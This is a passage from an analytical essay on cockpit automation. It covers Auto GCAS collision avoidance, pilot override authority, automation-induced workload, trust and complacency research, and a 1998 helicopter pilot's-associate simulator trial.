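3. It scans a patch of the map ahead, usually fan-shaped. In a turn the fan bends into the turn. The software cuts the patch into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each, which gives a side view of the terrain.
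4. It lays the predicted recovery over this side view. If the two touch anywhere, it starts the recovery.

The aircraft then rolls upright and pulls up until terrain clearance is assured, according to Air Force Reserve Command. The software can cancel the pilot's stick inputs during the manoeuvre, and it returns control to the pilot afterwards.

The software tests the recovery path rather than the aircraft's current path, so a jet can dive straight at a hill without triggering a response as long as an immediate pull-up would still clear the hill.

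A rough calculation shows why there is no time to ask. Suppose a jet dives at 30 degrees and 450 knots, or 231 metres per second, losing 116 metres of height every second. Allow one second for the roll. At speed V, dive angle γ and a pull of n times gravity, the pull-up itself uses about

height = V²(1 − cos γ) / (g(n − 1)),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. That gives 183 metres at 5 g, so the whole recovery takes about 300 metres. If the software had to wait 2.5 seconds for consent, it would have to ask at about 590 metres, and a competent pilot on a low attack run may pass through that height in a dive on purpose.

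Warning systems have the same difficulty. The F-16 had six warning systems before Auto GCAS, and Burns, from the development team, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the accident rate had not changed. The warnings could not help an unconscious pilot, and they often came so early that conscious pilots ignored them or switched them off.

### Three requirements in order

The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. Because preventing collisions comes last, the system stays inactive if a recovery might damage the aircraft or stop the pilot from doing his job, even though this leaves some crashes unprevented. Separate monitoring software checks that the components are working well enough for a safe recovery.

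Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* mentions a pilot override function, and pilots can also switch the whole system off. The override presumably has to be a deliberate action, because otherwise an unconscious pilot slumped against the stick would cancel the automatic recovery.

### Aircraft fitted and pilots saved

The system entered service on the F-16 in 2014 and on the F-35 in 2019. By 2022, all active F-22s, nearly all the Air Force's F-35As and about two-thirds of its F-16s had a version of it, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported that the US Navy was about to start installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers. Israel has ordered it for its F-16s.

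Lockheed Martin, which makes the system, credits it with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The company's head in Israel gave these figures when she announced the Israeli order, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The Air Force's figures differ, with Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* giving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft and The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) quoting a count of 15 people.

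Part of the disagreement concerns three F-22 incidents. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin counts only one. In June 2020, a pilot over Alaska was looking at a display while his aircraft rolled to 135 degrees, past vertical, and began to dive at about 600 mph. The software recovered it about 2,600 feet above the ground. In a disputed 2016 case, the system only sounded an alert, and the pilot pulled up himself. The F-22 version is also cruder because it keeps the aircraft above a minimum altitude that the pilot sets and does not adjust for terrain.

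These totals count successes, not how often the system acted when it shouldn't have or failed to act when it should. The Research Laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths of this kind also needs caution, because Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, describe 98% as a design figure based on past accidents. Griffin and colleagues reported better results in flight tests, but only for accidents with the landing gear up, which excludes most landings. The system also depends on satellite navigation and a map of the ground, so it may miss a mast built after the map was made.

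Two chevrons on the head-up display move together as an automatic recovery approaches, so the pilot can anticipate it. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot could misuse this cue to fly closer to the ground than he would have dared before.

### Why pilots accepted it

To find out when a recovery would annoy a pilot, the developers had pilots fly at terrain and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. Each pilot then rated his anxiety, which showed whether he had pulled up earlier or later than he meant to. From this the team calculated a "nuisance budget", the time between the point where pilots stop objecting to a recovery and the last point where a recovery still works. The software has to act within that interval, which must also allow for errors in the map or the predicted path. In the dive above, one second of the budget corresponds to 116 metres.

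Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, whose main concern was false alarms. The pilots liked the manoeuvre because it was the one they had learned to fly themselves. As test pilots with long experience of the system, they may not represent the views of an ordinary squadron. NASA's Mark Skoog, quoted in AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, described strong early resistance and then a "complete reversal" within weeks of the system entering service. Skoog had worked on the system and had reason to be pleased, though the further orders are consistent with his account.

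Britain's broader "safety net", an idea from the late 1980s, would have monitored the pilot and temporarily overridden his authority if he was partly or fully incapacitated. Taylor and colleagues recall that operators gave it "guarded acceptance" but doubted its reliability and its usefulness in combat, and that overriding the pilot "proved hard to sell".

The difference, I think, lies mostly in what each system has to judge.

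Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map, and a pilot can check the result by looking out of the window. The safety net had to assess whether the pilot was fit to fly, and a pilot assessed as unfit might disagree.

### Judging the pilot

Taylor and colleagues later proposed a more gradual version, which they worked through on a storyboard. It distinguished three kinds of disorientation:

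| Pilot's condition | Signs from the pilot | Signs from the aircraft | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of it | Weak: he seems relaxed and normal | Strong: height or attitude drifts | Warn him; pull up if he consents |
| Aware and coping | Strong: he stares at the instruments, under stress | Clear, though not always | Offer a recovery; avoid the ground unless he objects |
| Aware but unable to cope | Clear: overload or confused speech | Extreme | Recover unless he objects |

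The pilot would agree to these steps while planning the flight, under the PACT scheme of authority levels. Even in the last case, he could revoke the recovery. Taylor and colleagues preferred to keep him flying where possible, because a takeover could make him lose track of the tactical situation and delay his return to the controls.

The top row shows the weakness of monitoring the pilot. Unnoticed disorientation is considered the most dangerous kind, yet the pilot's body shows the least sign of it. Auto GCAS avoids this problem because it works without detecting why nobody has pulled up.

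Tucker, in *The Next Step Toward Autopilot in Combat*, quotes Mary Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot, as saying that a computer could sense better than a person that the person is about to pass out. That may well be true, but incapacitation is so rare that even a very good detector would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software checks the pilot once a minute and that he is incapacitated in one minute out of 100,000. It recognises 99% of those minutes and wrongly flags 1% of the normal ones. Over a million minutes of flying:

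| | Pilot incapacitated | Pilot competent |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 10 | 999,990 |
| Alarms | about 10 | about 10,000 |

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is genuine, and a competent pilot would lose control of his aircraft roughly once every 100 minutes. In general, if p is the share of minutes in which the pilot is incapacitated, s the share of those that the software catches and f its false-alarm rate,

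share of alarms that are genuine = sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

The false-alarm rate, f, would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 for half the alarms to be genuine. The brainwave software tested in a light aircraft was wrong about 15% of the time.

If software waits until the last moment to take over in a dive, the pilot is more likely to be in trouble when it acts. Few competent pilots let a dive go that far, so the share in trouble among those who do may be very high. If it were 90%, software that always took over at that point would be right nine times in ten, even with no information about the pilot.

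The two errors also have different consequences. If the system fails to take over from an unconscious pilot near the ground, he usually dies. An unnecessary takeover from a competent pilot may only delay him a few seconds and irritate him, but in combat a sudden climb can lift the aircraft out of the cover of a valley and into view of a missile battery. A takeover based on the pilot's condition could also last much longer than a pull-up, and so have more time to do harm.

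Because its trigger is narrow, Auto GCAS does nothing for a pilot who passes out at high altitude until his aircraft nears the ground. After the recovery, it returns control whether or not he has woken up. In the case Lockheed Martin describes, a student regained consciousness during the recovery and added his own pull on the stick. If he had stayed unconscious, he would have needed a system that could keep flying the aircraft afterward.

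Garmin's Autoland, which civil regulators first certified in 2020, does that for light aircraft. It can start by itself when the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft, and it flies to an airport and lands. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* describes its first use in a real emergency, near Denver in December 2025, when a King Air lost cabin pressure and controllers could not reach its two pilots. The owner later said the pilots had put on oxygen masks and were ready to resume control. If so, the system took over from people who could still fly, and they let it continue. A fighter pilot over enemy territory might be less willing to let software choose the nearest airport, since the enemy could control it.

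A pilot who knows he is disoriented has a simpler remedy. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes a companion to Auto GCAS, tested on the F-16 in 2010, that starts an automatic recovery when the pilot requests one. It needs no detector and leaves the pilot's authority intact, but it cannot help a pilot who does not realize he is disoriented.

### Why helicopters are harder

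Military helicopters fly low to hide behind trees and ridges, and they land in fields. A jet's path rarely comes close to the ground except near a runway or in an attack, so being close to the ground is good evidence of trouble. Helicopters fly that low routinely, so software that reacted to it would interrupt the crew constantly.

A helicopter's escape is also less certain. A fast jet can trade speed for height. Ignoring drag and engine power, the height available is V²/2g, which is about 2,700 metres at 450 knots. A helicopter has about 180 metres available at 60 metres per second, and about 11 at 15 metres per second. It cannot pull 5 g, and when heavily loaded it may have little spare power to climb. Stopping or turning would sometimes be better, so the software would have to choose between manoeuvres and could choose the wrong one.

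Wires make the choice harder because they are too thin to show up reliably on many sensors, and maps of ground height do not include them. A helicopter that climbs to avoid a slope may hit a cable it would otherwise have passed under. A laser scanner can detect some wires, depending on distance, angle and weather.

Helicopters have terrain warning systems that leave the reaction to the crew, but no helicopter equivalent of Auto GCAS appears to be in regular service. Work on avoiding collisions with other aircraft is further along. Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level* reports a simulation of the mid-air collision near Washington in which only ACAS-Xr, the rotorcraft version of the civil traffic-avoidance system, consistently avoided the crash. The simulation reconstructed only that encounter, and ACAS-Xr does not protect against hitting wires or hillsides.

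In a two-pilot helicopter, one pilot can take the controls if the other is incapacitated, so software that suspects a problem can alert the second pilot and leave the takeover to a person. If the alarm is false, the second pilot only has to glance across and ask a question. But at 30 metres above the trees, there may not be time even for that check.

### Should the pilot always be able to override it?

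NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, describes pilots as "adamant" about having final authority. The case for letting a competent pilot override the automation is strong, because he may see that the map is wrong or have a good reason to stay low. The override makes no difference if the pilot is unconscious, since he can't use it.

The disoriented pilot is the difficult case because he is awake and able to press a switch, but may be sure that he is upright when he is upside down. A correct recovery could feel like a malfunction to him. If the F-22 pilot over Alaska had used his final authority to cancel the recovery, he would probably have died.

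Removing the override would leave crews unable to stop faulty software. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a bad reading from a single sensor. The pilots could disable the software, but they first had to work out what was happening while struggling to control the aircraft. An override therefore protects a crew only if they can recognise the fault and act in time.

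The trade-off can be put in numbers. Let q be the share of automatic recoveries that are dangerously wrong, c the chance that the pilot cancels one of those in time, and r the chance that a disoriented pilot cancels a correct one and crashes. The override saves more aircraft than it loses if

qc > (1 − q)r.

If one recovery in 1,000 is dangerously wrong and pilots catch half of those, the override is worth having only if disoriented pilots cancel fewer than about one correct recovery in 2,000. There have been too few real recoveries to measure rates that small. This calculation also leaves out what pilots would do without an override, and some would probably switch the system off before take-off.

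On balance, the pilot should keep the override, but it should require a separate, deliberate action rather than ordinary pressure on the stick. He makes the more important decision earlier, while on the ground and fully conscious, when he chooses to fly with the system on. If his air force orders him to leave it on, his commanders have made that decision and share responsibility for what the software does.

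## How working with the system can add to workload

A crew has to attend to an associate many times in one flight, to read a proposal, approve a report or find a symbol that has moved. By contrast, a pilot can fly with Auto GCAS for years without having to deal with it. An associate reduces workload only if instructing it, checking its work and correcting its mistakes takes less effort than doing the task by hand.

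Take the sighting report again, with invented times. Writing it by hand takes the copilot 40 seconds. If the software drafts it, he needs 10 seconds to check the draft and 6 to approve it. A wrong draft costs him another 60 seconds, more than writing the report himself, because he also has to trace the error and remove a false symbol from the map. If 20% of the drafts are wrong, a report costs him on average

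6 + 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 28 seconds,

so the software saves him 12. At 40% the average is 40 seconds and the saving is gone.

In general, let m be the time the task takes by hand, a the time to approve, k the time to check and c the time to correct an error. The software saves time only if its error rate e satisfies

e < (m − a − k) / c.

Short tasks are poor candidates for this kind of help. If the report took only 15 seconds to write, approving and checking would take longer (16 seconds), so even flawless software would add work.

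The copilot can save the 10 seconds by not checking, but then wrong reports go out. If L is the harm done by an uncaught error, counted in seconds of extra work, checking is worthwhile when

L > k/e + c.

At a 20% error rate, checking is worthwhile if an error would waste more than 110 seconds. At a 2% error rate, that threshold rises to 560 seconds. Each check therefore seems less worthwhile as the software improves, though a missed error does as much harm as before.

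### Help at the wrong moment

A workload score averaged over a mission can improve even when the software adds work at the busiest moments. Suppose the copilot sends ten reports, eight on the quiet flight out and two during a fight. The software drafts the first eight correctly and gets the last two wrong, which is plausible because its information is least reliable just after the plan has failed. The copilot saves 24 seconds on each of the eight and loses 36 on each of the two, a net saving of 120 seconds, so the average score could show an improvement. But if a second in the fight matters to him as much as three seconds of quiet flying, the 72 seconds he loses count as 216, more than the 192 he saves, and the software has made his mission harder.

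Earl Wiener, who studied airline crews for NASA as computers entered their cockpits, coined the term "clumsy automation" in the late 1980s for automation that reduces work when there is little to do and adds to it when there is a lot. The crews he studied used flight management computers, which plan and steer the route. These made the cruise easier, but if a controller changed the runway late in the descent, one of the pilots had to type in a new approach, head down, as the aircraft neared the ground. Some crews then stopped using the computer and went back to simpler modes.

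*Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) collects older experiments that fit this pattern. In a 1962 simulator test with two pilots, more automation reduced workload, but workload still peaked at transitions between mission phases. A 1980 study found that workload at touchdown was no lower with autopilots than when flying by hand. The result about transitions is more troubling for an associate, because a new phase changes the set of active tasks, so the software is likely to rearrange the displays just then.

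Adaptive automation is supposed to add help when workload is high, so it should avoid clumsiness. Gawron describes a 1991 experiment with 24 students in which it improved performance, but the improvement was significant only in the early trials and shrank with practice.

### Changes the crew did not expect

Most cockpit automation has several modes, and the same control can do different things in each. On 20 January 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode, in which the similar-looking setting meant 3,300 feet a minute. At a typical approach speed of 145 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is about 850 feet a minute. The aircraft came down nearly four times as fast as the crew intended and hit a mountain, killing 87 people.

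At Nagoya in 1994, the crew of an Airbus A300 accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. Believing they had cancelled it, the pilots pushed the nose down to continue the approach while the autopilot trimmed the aircraft to climb. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

In both cases the automation worked as its designers intended. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that designers have to show a crew what the automation is doing when it works as intended as well as when it breaks. Otherwise the crew has to work it out by watching the aircraft, usually in a hurry.

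Some of this difficulty can be predicted from the software. Vakil and Hansman, whose work Gawron summarises, counted the independent paths through the automation logic of four Boeing airliners. They found that the logic for changing modes was extremely complex, and the 93 pilots they surveyed identified the same mode changes as troublesome.

An associate can also surprise a crew by changing a display based on something the pilots did. A pilot who finds a weapons page in place of the flight page has to find his airspeed again. He may wonder which of his actions the software classified as an attack, and whether it has changed anything else.

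### False alarms and the work of watching

Software that acts on weak evidence to avoid missing threats leaves the crew to deal with the false alarms. If nine alerts in ten are false and each takes 8 seconds to check, the crew spends an average of 80 seconds checking alerts to find one real threat.

Crews respond by checking less. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley tested this in 2007 with people who tracked a moving target while a warning aid helped them monitor a system. An aid that gave many false alarms damaged overall performance more than one that missed many faults. People responded more slowly to its alarms and relied on it less when it was silent. Gawron quotes the researcher Elwyn Edwards, who in 1976 distinguished an alarm's engineering reliability from its credibility to the people who hear it.

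Designers can suppress alarms when false ones are likely, but this can hide a real danger. On the DC-9 airliner, moving the wing flaps temporarily disabled the wind-shear warning. One crashed at Charlotte in July 1994 after meeting severe wind shear while its flaps were moving.

Watching automation is also tiring when nothing goes wrong. In their review *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews found that people who watch for rare signals over long periods report high workload. The evidence is less clear for cars that steer themselves under the driver's supervision. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some earlier studies found about the same workload as in manual driving, while others found a level unsuitable for the task. Proper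 supervision may save a driver very little effort, so a large saving may mean that the driver has stopped supervising.

In a 1998 Australian survey, some airline pilots said they had fallen asleep from boredom, while others said they had typed false data into the computer to make it do what they wanted. Task models are unlikely to include this extra work. Most of the pilots surveyed still did not think that automation had gone too far.

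Software that recommends decisions can create the same supervisory role. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that designers who mean to support a decision often end up automating it, which leaves the person as a passive supervisor. They don't support this with an experiment. In the Army helicopter, their argument would apply to a pilot who reads the scores for a recommended combat position instead of studying the ground. He has less to do until the scores are wrong, and then he has to start studying the ground late.

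### Taking over from outside the loop

People are out of the loop when they have lost track of a process because automation has been running it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this makes automation hard to work with. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators. The rest usually includes monitoring the automation and taking over in situations it can't handle. To take over, operators need skills that fade without practice and up-to-date knowledge of the situation, which they get mainly by controlling the process themselves. Because they have to take over in abnormal conditions, they need more skill than usual when they are least prepared. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

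Automation can also conceal a problem until it is severe. An autopilot may hold an aircraft steady as ice builds up on the wings, then reach its limit and disconnect, leaving the pilot with an aircraft that is already difficult to fly.

Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, point out that taking over from automation may take longer than handling the situation without it from the start. The person has to understand both what is happening and what the automation had been doing about it. They cite reviews from 2012 and 2018 which found that many of Bainbridge's ironies remained unsolved, although the 2018 review noted that aviation had become safer as people learned to manage them.

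Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues tried to measure the trade-off in 2014 with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies. They used 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Automation was divided into four stages, from gathering information to carrying out an action, and its degree was higher if the software did more within a stage or also covered later stages. NASA slides on the subject give the example of a collision-avoidance aid, which could show all nearby aircraft or only the most threatening one, and at a later stage could offer a choice of manoeuvres or just order a climb.

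Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. The measure, Kendall's tau, runs from −1 for exactly opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones.

| As automation increased | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while it worked | 16 | +0.51 |
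| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped people while it worked but hurt them when they had to do without it. Wickens calls this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. Reported workload fell in only six of the twelve experiments, did not clearly change in four and rose in two, and the average change narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

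Onnasch and colleagues also found that the trade-off was much steeper when the software went from analysing the situation to choosing the action. Among experiments that included both kinds of software, tau for performance after a failure was −0.90. They suggest that people stay aware of the situation by choosing actions themselves. That would favour an associate that marks threats and leaves the response to the crew, at least where sudden failure is a serious concern. But only two of the six experiments in this comparison seem to have measured performance after a failure, so the figure deserves little weight.

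In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that these findings apply to experts doing complex work. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments used people other than students. Those four, whose participants included airline pilots and air traffic controllers, gave little support to the general pattern.

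In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed crews in a full nuclear plant simulator, with software that helped carry out procedures. They report that situation awareness rose with more automation, but neither workload nor the crews' handling of failures changed as the meta-analysis predicted.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections to the experiment. The most important is that the failure was in a valve, which did not close, while the software supporting the crew kept working. The awareness test covered which plant readings mattered but not their current values. The experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure. It may have had too few crews to detect a difference. Finally, the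 operators' own ratings did suggest they felt further out of the loop with more automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they returned to the question of what should count as a failure, arguing that too narrow a definition also weakens a theory's ability to explain events.

In a cockpit, an engine can fail while the associate is working, or the associate itself can follow the wrong plan. More support may well help in the first case, as it seems to have done for the nuclear crews. The nuclear experiment provides little evidence about the second case, and most of the evidence on it comes from students doing simplified tasks. Bainbridge's reasoning still gives designers a good reason to prepare for an associate that follows the wrong plan, but nobody yet knows how much harder a trained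 helicopter crew would find that situation.

### How much the software should explain

If a crew can see why the associate recommends something, they can check it faster and notice sooner when it is wrong, but they also have to read the explanation. Suppose reading it takes the copilot 4 seconds. If the explanation cuts his check from 10 seconds to 5, he saves one second per report, and more if it helps him catch errors. If he still needs the full 10 seconds to check, the explanation adds 4 seconds to his work.

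In *Transparency of Automated Combat Classification* (2014), Tove Helldin and colleagues had fighter pilots identify objects from text alone, from text with a classification suggested by the software, or from both plus graphs of the sensor values and their uncertainty. The pilots made the most correct decisions and reported the most trust with the graphs, but they also reported slightly higher workload. Both versions with a suggestion took them significantly longer than text alone. The benefits might justify the extra time and workload when pilots are identifying a distant aircraft, but not when a missile is six seconds away.

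Other experiments found benefits without these drawbacks. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Joseph Mercado, Jessie Chen and colleagues (2016) had people assign simulated uncrewed vehicles to missions. For each mission, the software recommended two plans. It showed the plans alone, the plans with the reasons for them, or the plans with both the reasons and the likely outcomes, including their uncertainty. People accepted good recommendations and rejected bad ones more accurately when they saw more of this information. Neither their workload nor their response time increased.

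More explanation can also make decisions worse. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (2016), Julia Wright and colleagues had people guide a three-vehicle convoy with a route-planning aid that was right only 66% of the time. Seeing the aid's reasons improved their decisions and made them less likely to accept a bad route. When the aid gave more detail, their performance fell and they accepted bad routes more often.

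Experienced pilots may ignore what they don't need. Researchers at the University of Iowa and California State University, Long Beach, with support from NASA, had twelve airline pilots each fly alone in a Boeing 737 simulator and gave them emergencies that called for a diversion. A tablet recommended four airports. In half the flights, it also showed the factors behind the ranking, such as weather and fuel, and had sliders for changing how much each one counted. Pilots had an electronic checklist in these flights and a paper one in the others.

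The pilots resolved the emergencies in nearly the same time with either version, and their workload and awareness scores did not differ significantly. The severity of the emergency had a much larger effect, with the most severe adding about 14 points to the workload score. Seven of the twelve pilots used the sliders in one flight at most. With the fuller version, pilots who spent a larger share of the time on the tablet reported lower workload, but perhaps they read more because they were less busy. The two versions differed in both their checklists and their explanations, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the checklists from that of the explanations.

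The experiments differ in time pressure and in what the explanations contained, so they don't establish a single best amount of explanation. Explanation seems most useful when it resolves a doubt the pilot would otherwise have to investigate. For a new route, it could be a line such as "avoids radar, 6 minutes longer, bridge position uncertain", with the full scores on another page.

Software that learned its behaviour from data is harder for pilots to understand. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) argues that no amount of theoretical training would let pilots follow its calculations, so designers have to add separate explanations. These may leave out the factors that determined the result, whereas an associate with readable rules can at least display the rule it used.

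### Too much trust and too little

Complacency means checking automation less than its reliability warrants. In 1993 Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people fly a simple simulation, manage its fuel and watch an automated engine monitor. People whose monitor had constant reliability caught only about a third of its failures, while those whose monitor kept switching between high and low reliability caught about four-fifths. People who only watched the monitor caught nearly all its failures. So complacency appears mostly when people are busy with other tasks, as a crew with an associate nearly always is.

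Automation bias is the habit of relying on software's output instead of looking for information oneself. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges with or without an aid that alerted them to important events. When the aid missed an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. Students with the aid also often followed its instructions when the gauges showed that it was wrong.

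Adding a second, simpler aid does not necessarily protect people against this. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) describes simulated air traffic control in which software highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict, alongside a more advanced form of automation. The combination could help people when only the advanced automation failed. When both failed, people did worse, apparently because they had relied on the highlighting to direct their attention. An associate's map symbols and recommendations often come from the same data, so one sensor error could make both wrong.

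Too little trust also adds work. A copilot who writes his own report to compare with the draft spends 56 seconds on a 40-second task. One who switches the software off, as F-16 pilots did with their early ground warnings, loses its help when he needs it. Both may be acting sensibly if the software is poor, since the right amount of trust depends on how often the software is right and how serious a mistake would be.

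People cannot adjust their trust well unless the software behaves predictably. An associate that reliably recognises contact with the enemy but routinely fails during a planned attack is easier to work with than one that fails at random, even if both fail equally often. The crew can limit their checks of the first one to planned attacks. Prompt feedback helps too, because a pilot who never learns that a report contained the wrong position has no reason to check the next one.

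Feedback can also raise trust too much. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) asked people to look for camouflaged soldiers in pictures with the help of an imperfect detector. People distrusted the detector after seeing it make mistakes. When the researchers explained why it might make mistakes, people trusted and used it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

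Training with deliberate failures is a more direct remedy. For *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with a fault-finding aid. Those who experienced the aid's rare failures in training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who were only warned about them, though they still did not check everything they should have. More checking takes more time, so training that protects the crew from the aid's failures also reduces the time the aid saves them.

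Asking pilots whether they trust the software is not enough to judge any of this. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, note that it is still unclear how closely people's stated trust matches their use of automation. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme had tried to measure pilots' trust in flight a few years earlier.

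### Reducing the added work

Miller and Dorneich estimate that designing the user interface typically took 5% or less of the effort in an associate programme, even though pilots experience faults in any part of the system through the interface. They add that users often changed their first ideas about how they would like to work with an associate after even a short time with a real one. Designers therefore need to let pilots use a working version, even after asking for their preferences at the start.

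Advance notice of a change lets the pilot finish reading a value before it moves, or stop the change. The interval between the notice and the change has to suit the task. Half a second is too short for him to respond, and after thirty seconds he may have forgotten the notice or the situation may be different. In an emergency there may be no time for notice, and the system can then give him at most a brief record of what has changed.

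Easy reversal is attractive for displays because it adds no work when the change was right. One button could bring back the previous page. Miller and Dorneich also suggest keeping the previous screen visible in a small window. But if the software still infers that the crew is attacking, it will soon bring the weapons page back, and the pilot will have to remove it again. The button therefore also has to correct the inference or block the change for a while. A block can last longer than the mistake and suppress help the pilot wants later. The button also cannot recall a report that another unit has already read.

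The timing of interruptions can matter almost as much as the quality of the advice. In Parasuraman and Miller's *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems* (2004), people diagnosed engine faults with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The patient version of the aid gave a few seconds' warning before offering advice and did not interrupt people who were already looking into the fault. The impatient version interrupted them and urged them on to the next step. People did about as well with the patient version at 60% reliability as with the impatient version at 80%.

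Nylin and colleagues propose something similar for air traffic control. In their example, two aircraft are on conflicting paths. The software's best solution would turn one of them too close to the neighbouring controller's airspace, which it has no authority to arrange, so it consults the controller when his other work allows and while the turn is still possible. The timing of these consultations varies, but the level of detail stays the same so that he knows what to expect. They worked this out on a single scripted case and have not shown that it reduces workload.

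The software can hold a message until the pilot has a pause only if it can recognise the pause and the message is not urgent. If it misjudges the pilot's workload, it may delay an urgent warning or interrupt the pilot during a landing. Messages held back during a fight can also arrive together as soon as the fight ends, creating a new peak in workload.

Stable displays avoid the need for many of these remedies, because the pilot can find each item in its usual place without searching. Designers can also require a new arrangement to be better than the old one by a set margin before it replaces it. Suppose the pilot spends 3 seconds searching after a rearrangement, then saves half a second every time he looks at the display. He has to look six times to make up the lost time, or twelve if the software later changes everything back and he has to search again. A short task may end before then,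 so the software should leave the display alone. Screen size limits this approach, because some items, like the Army helicopter's route window, have to move when they would cover a target.

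## What trials have measured

A simulation Boeing ran at Mesa, Arizona, in February and March 1998 provides the clearest published evidence that an associate can save a crew more work than it adds. Eight pilots in four crews flew the same helicopter cockpit with and without the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate. Most other trials have measured only pilots' opinions of the help they got.

### The same cockpit with and without the associate

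According to Miller, each crew flew four full missions of 60 to 90 minutes, two with the associate and two without. The simulated helicopter had the same advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment in every mission, so only the associate software differed. The missions were about equally complex, and the order varied between crews so that practice would not favour either version. The crews also flew 14 shorter scenarios, half of them with the associate, that focused on particular functions.

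People played the headquarters, the artillery and up to three accompanying aircraft. They changed the crews' orders mid-flight, and the crews chose their own tactics. Before the tests, pilots spent an average of 13.9 hours in the classroom and 10.8 hours in the simulator over two weeks.

On the NASA-TLX questionnaire, the pilots' mean workload was 46 points out of 100 with the associate and 57 without it. Miller gives no margin of error for this difference of 11 points, but his test statistic (F = 11.524, with 1 and 6 degrees of freedom) is enough to work one out. When there are only two conditions, the square root of F equals the difference divided by its standard error, so

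standard error = 11 / √11.524 ≈ 3.2 points.

With six degrees of freedom, the 95% margin of error is 2.45 times the standard error, or about 8 points. The real saving for pilots like these could be from about 3 to 19 points.

Even that range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the eight pilots as independent. The two pilots in each crew flew every mission together, so a flight that was easy for one was likely to be easy for the other. Four crews are also a very small sample. If the associate made no difference and each crew's result were a coin toss, all four results would still go the same way one time in eight.

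Pilots reported lower workload on most of the questionnaire's scales. Mental demand, physical demand (from 54 points to 40), time pressure (62 to 46) and effort (63 to 49) all fell significantly. Frustration fell from 53 to 46, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Physical demand may have fallen because the software called up pages that the pilots would otherwise have reached by pressing buttons.

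The pilots rated their own performance on the TLX at 42 with the associate and 35 without, which was not a reliable difference. On the standard form of this scale a higher score means worse performance, so if Boeing scored it that way, the small difference went against the associate. Yet on another questionnaire, the same pilots rated themselves more effective with the associate, by an average of more than half a point on a five-point scale covering four kinds of mission task. Miller suggests that on the TLX they judged themselves by how well they should have done with the cockpit they had. If so, neither rating can replace a measurement of what the crews achieved.

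### Ratings of the software's judgement

Pilots also rated how often the software recognised that they had begun actions on contact, the Army's response to meeting an enemy. The average was 4.15, where 4 meant "frequently" and 5 "always". The average was 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then", for how often the software started that task when they meant to carry on past the threat. These ratings are impressions of frequency, so they cannot be converted into the share of contacts the software missed or the share of its inferences that were wrong. A pilot may remember one badly timed display change better than several he hardly noticed.

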